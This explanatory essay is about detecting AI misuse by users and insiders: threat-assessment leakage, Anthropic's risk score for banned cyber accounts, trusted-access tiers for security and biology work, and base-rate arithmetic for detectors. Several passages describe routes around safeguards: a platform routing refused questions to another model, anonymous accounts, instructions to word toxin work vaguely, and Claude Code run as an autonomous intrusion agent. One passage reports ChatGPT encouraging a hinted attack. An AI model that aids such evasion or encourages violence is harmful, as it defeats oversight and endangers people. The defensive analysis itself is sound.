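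When employees use an AI system at work, their coworkers and managers can still notice warning signs, but nobody may connect those signs with the chat logs. ChatGPT's business plans cover more than 9 million users at over a million companies, and the terms largely restrict OpenAI's access to the content, according to an earlier Mother Jones article (2026). OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but one AI expert told the magazine that they are often a "total blind spot". A threat assessor, a specialist who judges whether someone is likely to turn violent, described about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots. Most concerned possible violence at companies, and investigators found the chats only after opening the cases for other reasons. The assessor spoke anonymously about confidential cases, so this account can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests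 that an employer would learn more from the AI logs of someone whose colleagues are already worried than from reading everyone's.

Technical preparation is the warning sign that carries over best to AI use. In the 2005 sabotage study, an insider might test a logic bomb on the employer's network, where an administrator would see it only by looking at the right machine, whereas someone who wants an AI model to write the program has to describe it to the model first.

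This could also give more time to act than the day or less available in most of the sabotage cases that Claycomb and colleagues timed. A 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at his school in Finland in May 2025 had spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Mother Jones reports that he made hundreds of queries over nearly four months. One case can't establish a typical interval, though, and an accountant who already knows where the salary records are may need no preparation beyond a single request.

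Some users state their intent outright. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded her hobbies and the places she went, and described waiting for her in a parking lot, shooting her if she rejected him and then killing himself. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) adds that he claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. He eventually pleaded guilty. The provider had a written record of his target, method and deadline, which is more than most of the employers in the insider studies had, but it couldn't tell whether he had the guns.

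### A risk score for 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public evidence on technical preparation comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts. They are a subset of the accounts the company banned, because the team chose only those with enough detail to identify the techniques the user had attempted.

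The team summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of what attackers do at each stage, from scouting a target to damaging it. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Maximum points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
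| Threat (the actor) | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability (the model's contribution) | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user reached it through an interface that can automate actions |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

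Claude itself grades the user's technical skill, from the prompts and the use of tools.

Guru and colleagues add scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Multiplication suits predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack missing an essential ingredient will fail. The team wanted to know which cases deserve attention, and for that purpose a zero on one factor shouldn't cancel the other two. Suppose a user with obvious criminal intent gets the model to write working malware, but investigators know of no victim. If the account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, it scores 60 by addition and zero by multiplication. The team also had in mind a novice who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. This user's intent is harmless, but the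 company would still want to know what its model had done.

The team acknowledges that, because the score is a sum, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The score is a reasonable way to decide which case to open first, but it is a bad way to decide whom to punish because it doesn't measure guilt. A user could get up to 65 points from the model's contribution and the impact without any malice.

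Skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score. The team measured this with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. After they removed skill from the total, so as not to compare it with itself, its correlation with the remaining score was about 0.28. The number of different techniques an account used had a correlation of about 0.27 with the risk score. Squaring these figures shows that skill could account for about 8 percent of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7 percent. The median account used 16 techniques, a range that might have indicated a well-funded group five years ago.

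One account in the data belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It differed from them because its operators had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a set of hacking tools, so the model could break into systems and choose what to probe next without waiting for instructions. The operators set the campaign's direction and controlled the final removal of the data. ATT&CK has no entry for this way of working, so a detector that counts recognized techniques would have ranked the campaign among dozens of medium-risk ones.

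The best marker of a high score was lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine in a victim's network goes on to others. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for this, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Stealing stored passwords and planting hidden access points on web servers were also several times more common among the riskiest accounts. Far more accounts, 560, used Claude for help with malware, but high and low scorers did this kind of preparatory work at about the same rate. Lateral movement was therefore the rarer but more informative sign, and the same may have been true of technical groundwork among the saboteurs.

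The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher also rose, from 33 percent in the first six months of the study to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that misusers are moving toward riskier work without becoming more skilled, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Scores may also have risen because up to 35 points depend partly on how much the model can contribute, so the same request could score higher after a more capable model comes out. The danger would then have grown even if users hadn't changed.

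By the standard that the last section applied to the Critical Pathway's scores, a provider can't learn much from these findings about which users to worry about. Every account in the study had already been banned, so the findings can help a provider tell worse misusers from milder ones, but not from innocent users. Companies hire security testers to break into their networks and move from machine to machine, and a tester's requests could look much like an intruder's. We would need to know how often innocent users ask for help with this kind of lateral movement, and the study doesn't report that.

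This gap is more frustrating than the same gap in insider research. Keeney and colleagues had no records of the contented employees at thousands of other firms, but an AI provider has records of its innocent users as well as the guilty ones. It could draw a random sample of accounts that asked for similar help, have investigators score them without knowing which ones the company had banned, and publish the distributions of scores for banned and other accounts. Investigators would have to read the work of people who had done nothing wrong, which is a real drawback, but a fairly small sample might be enough.

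The score also has a circularity problem. An account moving through a victim's network (lateral movement) has shown intent and caused damage, and both earn points, so the technique was almost bound to go with a high score. The team avoided this problem when it examined skill. For lateral movement, however, it claims "predictive power", although the technique predicts Anthropic's own score rather than an independent measure of harm, such as the victims' losses. The company also designed the score, chose the accounts and built the model that grades the users.

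Choosing accounts with plenty of detail probably favored careless or talkative users. Someone who spread the work over several accounts, or asked for one innocuous piece at a time, would have left less to map and could easily be missing from the sample. The study is therefore most useful to an investigator with many confirmed cases, who has good reason to review those with live activity inside a network first.

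### Does telling a chatbot count as leakage?

When the Florida analyst described his plans, he did what threat assessors call leakage. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) defines leakage as communicating to a third party an intent to harm a target. For example, the night before Maurice Clemmons killed four police officers near Seattle in 2009, he told some people to watch television the next day because he was going to shoot some cops. If he had said this to the officers, it would have been a direct threat.

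Many attackers never make a direct threat, even though direct threats get more attention than leakage. Meloy and O'Toole cite two studies covering 58 people who attacked or assassinated public figures, none of whom had threatened the target or the police beforehand. Leakage is more common. Silver and colleagues found it in 35 of the 63 active shooters they studied (56 percent), including seven of the eight who were under 18, and nobody who heard it told the police.

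These figures come from 63 cases that the FBI researchers chose out of 160 because the police files on them were detailed enough, much as Anthropic's team chose its accounts. The FBI researchers had no comparison group of people who say violent things and never act, and they warn readers not to treat the behaviors as predictive. In 1966, Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasized about going up the campus tower with a deer rifle and shooting people. Five months later he did it, killing 14. The psychiatrist defended his decision not to report Whitman by explaining that other students had made similar references to violence, and those students may well have been harmless.

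Telling a chatbot probably counts as leakage under the wording of the definition. Meloy and O'Toole write that third parties are "typically other people", but they also count diaries, journals and means of communication that nobody had invented yet. Sirhan Sirhan wrote in his diary for months that Robert Kennedy must die, and they treat this as leakage. They add the condition that threat assessors or mental health professionals could have discovered the material before the attack. A chat log meets this condition if the provider keeps it and has some way of finding the relevant part.

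The statistics may not carry over to chatbot conversations. Meloy and O'Toole suggest that people leak to get attention, to frighten someone, to feel powerful, or because they can't contain their anxiety about their plans. Several of these motives require an audience, and nobody can frighten a chatbot. Ranting at one also has no social consequences, so many harmless people may tell it things they would never tell a friend. In that case, violent talk in a chat log would be weaker evidence than the same words spoken to a person.

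An attacker who wants practical help does have a reason to tell a chatbot more than he tells his friends. Meloy and O'Toole class research, planning and preparation separately, as "pathway" behavior. That distinction seems useful when reviewing chats. Millions of people say "I could kill him" in anger. A user who then asks when a named person leaves work has begun to act on that anger. Such questions are probably rarer among people who are only venting, but no one can say how much rarer without data on them.

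A friend who hears a threat knows the speaker and can ask what he meant. Meloy and O'Toole advise assessors never to judge a single instance of leakage without looking for other warning behaviors, but a provider often has only the chat to look at. The friends and relatives in the FBI's cases knew the speaker, yet they didn't call the police about what they heard. They may have thought it was a joke, felt loyal, or feared overreacting. A provider has no family ties to discourage it from reporting, and it has a record of the exact words.

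The company that runs a chatbot may be the only one that can see warning signs in how people use it. On social media, strangers can see an alarming post and report it, but hardly anyone outside the company sees a chatbot conversation. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, a summary of a policy report on violent planning, notes that signs of such planning may appear in private chatbot conversations before there is a public threat or clearly illegal conduct. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a cluster of extremist incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which existing counterterrorism monitoring almost never detected the attackers' use of AI.

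### One question from four people

Suppose four people ask a chatbot how long police usually take to reach a school shooting. A novelist wants to get the timing of a chapter right. A mother has found something alarming in her son's notebook. A researcher is comparing rural and urban districts. The fourth person is planning an attack and wants to know how long he will have. Their prompts could be identical, and a good answer for the first three would also help the fourth. A safety classifier that receives only the prompt would have to give all four the same score.

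Their other messages may help to tell them apart. The novelist has probably pasted in earlier chapters, the mother may ask whom to call, and the researcher will want sources and averages. The attacker is more likely to ask about one particular school on one particular day. But a novelist may set the book in a real school and plan the attack more carefully than many attackers would. The mother may copy out her son's threats, so her account contains someone else's real plan. The researcher may need the operational details that look most suspicious. And an attacker who knows that providers ban people can claim to be writing a novel.

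Real logs are just as ambiguous. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 asked ChatGPT which phones "do not require personal information for activation", according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). Someone hiding from an abusive partner or avoiding advertisers might ask the same thing. The man accused of the Florida State shooting had asked when the student union was busiest, which a student might ask to avoid a lunch line. He also asked what happens to school shooters in court and, three minutes before the first shots, how to take the safety off a shotgun. The sequence is alarming in hindsight, but a reviewer who had seen only the first two questions might have taken him for a curious student following the news.

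Journalists who test AI systems can also look like attackers. To test ChatGPT, a Mother Jones reporter asked it how to keep a rifle working reliably and then mentioned plans to shoot "a lot of things in a short amount of time". ChatGPT replied with tips and encouragement. This is fair evidence that the safeguards missed an obvious hint, but the reporter's ChatGPT account now contains something close to an attacker's question. A detector that caught every such request would also flag people who are testing the safeguards.

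The same person can do both legitimate security work and cybercrime. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the firms he had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, he had a real record of legitimate security work, but it would not have proved that his intentions were good.

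A provider does better to look at an account's activity over time than at a single prompt. It can check whether the questions converge on a named target, whether the user is gathering means as well as information, and whether a stated purpose fits the rest of what they do. Anthropic is building such signals for hacking, including long chains of steps that an agent carries out without a person. Researchers have also begun to test AI for assessing the risk of violence. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with two trained people in applying a standard protocol for assessing terrorist radicalization. Such comparisons can show whether a model reads a case as specialists do, but not whether the specialists' signs predict violence. A trained assessor also normally has interviews and records from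 outside the chat.

### Chatbots that deepen a grievance

One element of the Critical Pathway model is that an employer can make a disgruntled worker worse by handling him badly. An AI system can do this more directly, because the user may be discussing the grievance with it. Chatbots tend toward sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, uses the term "facilitated fixation" for vulnerable people who seek validation from a chatbot and can get a plan of action from it within minutes. In another case that Mother Jones describes, a Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking.

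This testimony comes from people who see the worst cases, so it can't show how chatbots affect angry users in general. Some of those users may calm down after an hour of typing, and threat assessors will never hear of them. *AI Chatbots* (2026), an official review by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, found little scientific evidence so far that design features such as sycophancy cause emotional harm across a population, although studies increasingly find a correlation between chatbot use and such harm. That correlation could also arise if lonely or distressed people turn to chatbots more.

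How chatbots respond when someone brings them a grievance is an easier question to answer. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has tested 11 chatbots with a benchmark called Elevate. Mackenzie Rice, the foundation's adviser, explained in an interview with Jankowicz (2026) for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that users in some test conversations ask about extremist ideas, while users in others express a grievance. The model should recognize when to refuse or hold back in the first kind, and avoid escalating the user's ideological complaint in the second. A model fails a conversation when most of the judges fail it. The foundation didn't require unanimity because the governments, companies and civil society groups it consulted disagreed about when venting becomes dangerous, as did the human evaluators who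 marked the conversations.

That disagreement also affects monitoring. If people who have thought hard about extremism can't agree on whether a conversation is acceptable, the scores from a classifier trained on their labels will also be uncertain, even if they look precise.

Goerlich (2026), in *Evaluating Configurations for Reducing Problematic Emotional Engagement in Enterprise LLM Deployments*, argues that company chatbots can trigger the psychological drivers behind malicious insider acts, and reports that certain settings and filters reduce problematic engagement with employees. This reduction may not lead to fewer insider acts, and because such acts are rare, it would take a long time to find out. Still, a company loses little by trying these changes, since they don't require it to judge any individual employee.

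Chatbots that amplify grievances also make their logs harder to interpret. One of the threat assessors told Mother Jones that chatbots collect details from what a person types and mirror the person's thoughts back. After several weeks of this, a transcript may contain an elaborate theory of persecution that the model mostly wrote, building on a few bitter sentences from the user. A reviewer should separate the user's ideas from the model's additions, and give most weight to the names, places and plans that the user brought up without prompting.

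## Limiting what each user can do

Many innocent people show the same warning signs as misusers, so employers and providers also need protections that work when nobody knows who the misuser is. The main one is to limit what each person can do. For example, an accountant who can't open the salary records can't leak them, even if he is angry about his pay.

Security specialists rely on four old principles to limit what each user can do. Least privilege means that each user and each program gets only the access its job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave this principle its standard wording in 1975. Need-to-know applies the same idea to information. Executive Order 13526, which set the US government's rules for classified information in 2009, requires anyone who opens a secret file to have both a security clearance and a need for that particular file in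 their official work.

Separation of duties splits a sensitive task between people so that no one can complete it alone. If one employee orders the goods and another approves the payment, a thief needs an accomplice. David Clark and David Wilson borrowed the idea from bookkeeping for their 1987 model of commercial computer security. Prompt revocation means ending someone's access as soon as the reason for it ends. The classic evidence for it comes from the 2005 sabotage study by Keeney and colleagues.

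### How the saboteurs got in

Employers had hired 57 percent of the saboteurs as system administrators and had given another 33 percent some other kind of privileged access when they joined. By the time of the attack, only 43 percent had authorized access to the system. Employers had disabled access for 31 percent, but not for the other 26 percent, who had left.

Prompt revocation would have helped most directly in that last group, about a quarter of the cases. It would have done little about the 43 percent, nearly all of whom were still employed. The 31 percent are the most instructive because they attacked after their employers had revoked their access. One organization fired a system administrator and disabled his account immediately, but forgot about his remote access through the firewall and didn't change the root password, which gives full control of a machine. He got back in after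 business hours and took the system down for three days.

Across all the cases, a third of the insiders used someone else's username and password, and a fifth used an unauthorized account they had created themselves. Others used accounts shared by several employees. In the 26 cases with data on shared passwords, 65 percent of the organizations hadn't changed them when an employee left. An employer therefore has to revoke all of a departing employee's access, including access through shared passwords.

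These figures show how revocation fails but not how often it works, because the study would not have included a fired employee who found every route closed and gave up.

Revoking access can also come too late. A system administrator at a defense manufacturer moved the company's production software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, a logic bomb he had planted earlier deleted the software, and the company put the damage at more than $10 million. Having a coworker hold the tapes was a crude separation of duties, but it depended on that coworker resisting intimidation. Keeney and colleagues recommend technical controls that prevent one administrator from releasing a logic bomb alone.

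### The same limits on an AI system

An AI system needs these limits in a different form, because much of what a user could misuse is the model's ability rather than a file or a machine. Providers apply least privilege through capability tiers, which give different groups of users different models or safeguards. OpenAI published an example in which a user asks for an attack on a known flaw in web software. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write the attack and offers a scanner that checks for the flaw. For a user with trusted access, it builds a vulnerable test server and writes the attack.

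A tier can also cover a single subject, which is the nearest equivalent of need-to-know. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for security professionals who want extra access, approval relaxes only the hacking filters and leaves the biology filters in place.

A stricter option is to give users a model's results without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users can prompt a model directly. Customers of the company's Claude Security tool can have Mythos 5 scan their code and get a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't ask it for an attack. A list of unpatched flaws would be useful to an attacker, so the tool is safe only if customers scan code they own.

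With AI agents, which act through tools such as email and file storage, the employer sets most of the limits. If a company's assistant can read every finance folder and any employee can ask it questions, an employee with no right to the salary records can get them by asking, because the employee in effect has the assistant's access. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The usual remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person asking, and sometimes fewer. For example, an agent that helps someone with invoices doesn't need to be able to send files outside the company.

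Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, work against some kinds of misuse and not others. Anthropic found that the personas on the dating apps sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about 170,000 a day. A request cap on new accounts might have slowed the studio, but it could rotate between accounts, and an honest companion app might need the same volume. No reasonable cap would have affected the Finnish schoolboy, who made hundreds of queries over nearly four months, or a few a day.

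Access can also expire. Organizations in Anthropic's program must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so a key copied by a departing employee soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, long-lived keys will not work even in the lowest tier. But the guide gives no end date for the approval itself. A fixed term of a year or two would force someone to check whether the user still does the same job and needs the access.

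Revoking access is harder for a provider than for an employer, because a provider usually bans an account and the person can open another, as the operator in one of the biology cases below did. A provider that has seen a user's passport and a live photograph is more likely to recognize that person if they return. When users work for a deployer, the provider depends on the deployer to remove those who leave the company.

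Revoking a user's access doesn't take away what they have already made. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who had used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The ban ended the design work but didn't affect the system, which ran on its own machines with other models.

### Extra access for security professionals

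Filters that stop intruders also stop hired security testers, and trusted access programs exist partly to solve this problem.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, would get access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company didn't plan to release generally. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, later reported that about 150 more organizations would join.

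A government can also end access for many users at once. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the successor model, Mythos 5, over national security risks, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Two weeks later, the government let the company release the model to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

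In October, Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest one.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Work it allows | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks and the tools for them | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
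| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also proof of testing work, such as certifications or accreditation | Also proof of authority to test such systems |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual applicant shows Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization sends one application through an owner or administrator and attests that it has certain security controls, which in the upper two tiers include background checks. After approval, an administrator usually has to assign access to particular people. If a company exceeds its user limit in the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users. But on the Team plan, Defense Access goes to every user,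 including those with no security job, so a small company on that plan can't apply least privilege among its own staff.

At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which reduces their privacy. Organizations that already have an exemption from retention for the Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally with zero data retention, so some of the most trusted customers may leave the least evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it can remove a member who uses the program to serve customers without getting separate approval.

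OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorized attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity, and register a physical security key, which protects the account if someone steals only their password. Blue reduces refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Red reduces refusals on both Sol and Astra and adds models specialized for cybersecurity, one of which, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Approved testers normally work with standard safeguards because they have to switch the extra access on. This protects more against accidents than malice, since someone who intends misuse can switch it on too.

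Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, and a project that already has zero data retention must set up separate safety processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says individuals can lose access if they turn off the extra account security or no longer have a qualifying key.

These checks keep out impostors well, but they do much less to stop a real tester who decides to rob a client. A passport and a certificate show who someone is and what they can do, but not what they intend. Anthropic lets applicants offer links to bug bounty profiles as evidence, and the extortionist who claimed bounties from two of his victims might have had a strong profile. A tester who passes honestly may also decide to do harm later, as nearly all the convicted American spies did. Verification still gives users a reason not to misuse the system, because the provider can give the police their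 real names.

Vetting also favors established organizations. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access can cite its company's annual report, a security certificate, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. A new company may have none of these. Small testing firms have a separate route, which requires a registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Independent researchers are limited to the first tier, regardless of skill.

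Some grounds for refusal have little to do with the applicant's conduct. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment an organization works in, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest tester can't resolve a concern about their country's legal environment by sending better evidence.

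### Extra access for biologists

OpenAI's biology program asks the applicant's institution to do some of the monitoring. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organization to describe its research and to use the models only for purposes OpenAI approves, such as vaccine development. The organization must have channels for reporting misconduct and controls on insider risk, such as periodic access reviews and separation of duties for privileged roles. It must also name someone responsible for insider threats and for overseeing its use of the program. If it suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend or end its access without a refund.

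A provider has no supervisor at the laboratory to notice a change in a scientist, but under these terms the laboratory has promised to report suspected misuse. This only helps if the laboratory is willing to keep its promise, and a report could cause the whole laboratory to lose access.

OpenAI has a separate program for its specialized biology models. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and analyzing data, and a Research tier for frontier work. Only a limited set of approved organizations can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. A member of the organization applies, and a verified owner or administrator must give a separate final approval. Access can't be extended to outside users or customer-facing products.

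OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, even though Research users have the most dangerous capabilities. This is sensible if the extra review for Research reliably picks out trustworthy organizations, but risky if it doesn't.

Here, too, large institutions got access first. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. Academic laboratories can now apply through a separate plan, but it is limited to American universities and doesn't include API access.

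### Five cases in biology

The scientists described in Anthropic's September 2026 report would probably have passed a credential check, because they were real researchers. Several had state support. They had evaded the company's regional rules, some using anonymous accounts.

In the first case, a filter blocked every request for help with a grant application. The research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, which might help people develop vaccines or weapons. The application pointed to civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. The developer had set up the platform to send a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. The developer later added a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this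 code because the developer had described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

The second researcher studied how bird flu adapts to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks from an account with an auto-generated username. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company estimates that the help was mostly clerical.

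The third case was the shared reseller account, whose customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one customer used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

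The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons. One told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. The filters mostly let this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts' work on new compounds.

These cases are unusual for science on the platform, even at the institutions that worry Anthropic most. The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

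### Can a filter read intent?

Anthropic argues from these cases that a filter can't reliably separate beneficial from harmful work in advanced biology, because the same work can serve either purpose and a competent misuser will mention only the beneficial one. The provider therefore has to consider who the user is and which institution is behind them, and keep records that could reveal misuse. Anthropic concludes that trusted access programs are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

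The premise about dual use is hard to dispute, since several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

The five cases are weaker evidence than they first appear that a filter can't read intent from a single technical request, though that claim is also plausible. The filters did what Anthropic designed them to do in four of the cases, blocking requests in the first two and letting the work through in the last two. Anthropic also doesn't assert that any of these scientists meant harm, so nobody knows whether a filter that approved their requests made a mistake. Investigators found some of their clues in the text itself, such as the military institute and the instruction to be vague, and a filter that read an account's whole history might find some of them too.

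The premise about institutions is the weakest. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and the toxin researchers had government programs behind them. A trusted access program selects for credentials like these, but here the state connection was part of what worried Anthropic. The affiliations showed which government might benefit from the research, which is useful to know, but they don't help distinguish one scientist from another. A provider that relies on affiliation will reject an innocent virologist at a suspect institute and accept a dangerous one at a famous university. Many of the American scientists on whom the FBI's anthrax investigation focused had credentials that would have made them strong applicants to such a program.

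Instead of using filters or trusted access, a provider could withhold a capability from everyone, or build a narrow tool that returns only certain results, as Claude Security does with patches.

The cases suggest that filters work well on a short list of clearly dangerous subjects, and that a provider needs some way to investigate everything else. The toxin researcher had an anonymous account behind a reseller, so investigators could only ban it. With a verified name, an employer to call and a stored record of the work, they could at least have asked why the reports had to be vague.

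### Users who go elsewhere

Limiting what users can do with one model is useful only to the extent that they can't get the same help from another. Open-weight models are the hardest alternative to control because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. There is no account to suspend, no provider keeps a log, and the user can often remove the safeguards.

Some misusers already use Claude to build systems that run on local models. Anthropic banned a defense researcher in China for building software to pick targets among air defenses, which the researcher had connected to a model running on an internal network. The system in Mali ran on local models from the start. In both cases, a ban would have hurt most during development, because the local model did the work afterward.

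The alternatives don't seem to have been good enough to replace Claude completely. Users of the covert biology platform kept finding ways to get back to Claude, even though the platform could send their questions to more permissive models. The bird flu researcher stayed with a weak Claude model for weeks. People wouldn't go to this trouble for a model they could easily match elsewhere, so the limits probably did hinder them, roughly by the difference between the model they wanted and the best one they could get.

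That difference shrinks as other models improve. Anthropic describes Project Glasswing as a period in which defenders could fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. The plan makes sense for software because a patch keeps working after that period ends. In biology, a delay helps less unless somebody uses it to develop vaccines or better ways of detecting outbreaks. Copying can also shorten the delay. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous capabilities even if few of those answers concern biology or hacking, and the stronger model's safeguards don't carry over.

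Refusals also push honest users away. If a filter keeps blocking a vaccine researcher, they may download an open-weight model and keep using that instead, and the provider can no longer see what their laboratory does. This is a good reason to make trusted access quick and easy for ordinary scientific work.

### When a trusted member turns

A trusted tier gathers the users who could do the most damage and removes some of the obstacles in their way. Suppose that 200 organizations each give the highest level of access to 25 people, and that one person in 10,000 (an invented rate, since nobody knows the real one) turns to serious misuse in a given year. The chance that at least one of the 5,000 users does so is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39 percent. If each organization needs only 12 seats, the chance falls to about 21 percent. Careful vetting lowers the rate, but every extra seat raises the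 overall chance of misuse, so a company that gives access to people who might need it someday takes a real risk for very little benefit.

Most of those people work for the member organization, and the provider may know only their names. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lets administrators add anyone from the testing team named in the application, up to the limit, without applying again. The organization has attested to background checks, but their quality is up to the organization.

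Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process for individual Daybreak Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to reapply. The fault is not evidence that anyone who passed verification caused harm. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to copy its restricted Mythos models, although seven Chinese laboratories ran campaigns against its public ones. That is encouraging, but Anthropic has less data to examine when a customer is exempt from data retention.

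The closest thing to a documented leak involves those exemptions. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert biology platform, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, so people Anthropic had never checked benefited from a privilege that depends on trust. A trusted access program could leak the same way if a member let outsiders send requests through its account. Both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid members to pass on their access without permission, but to enforce that rule, a provider has to notice when one customer's traffic comes from many different people, which is difficult if it keeps no content.

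## Detecting misuse when misusers are rare

Even with access limits, some misusers have everything they need, so providers and employers also have to detect misuse as it happens. The main obstacle is that misusers are rare, so a detector that flags only a small share of innocent users will still flag far more of them than misusers.

### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate, b, is the share of users who are misusing their access. Sensitivity, s, is the share of misusers that a detector flags, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent users that it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are misusers, which is what someone opening a case most wants to know.

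Among N users there are b × N misusers, and the detector flags s × b × N of them. It also flags f × (1 − b) × N innocent users. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and gives:

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When the base rate of misuse is much smaller than the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is close to the sensitivity times the base rate, divided by the false positive rate. Halving the false positive rate then nearly doubles that share, while raising sensitivity from 95 to 100 percent increases it by only about a twentieth.

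Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to misusers (all numbers here are invented). Its detector flags 95 percent of the misusers' accounts and 0.1 percent of the others. A second review then keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and 1 percent of the false ones.

| | Misusers | Innocent users | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
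| Accounts the detector flags | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Accounts the second review keeps | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

The second review makes the list far more useful, but at ten minutes a case, 101,000 cases would occupy about nine people for a year. The two stages together also miss 145 of the misusers.

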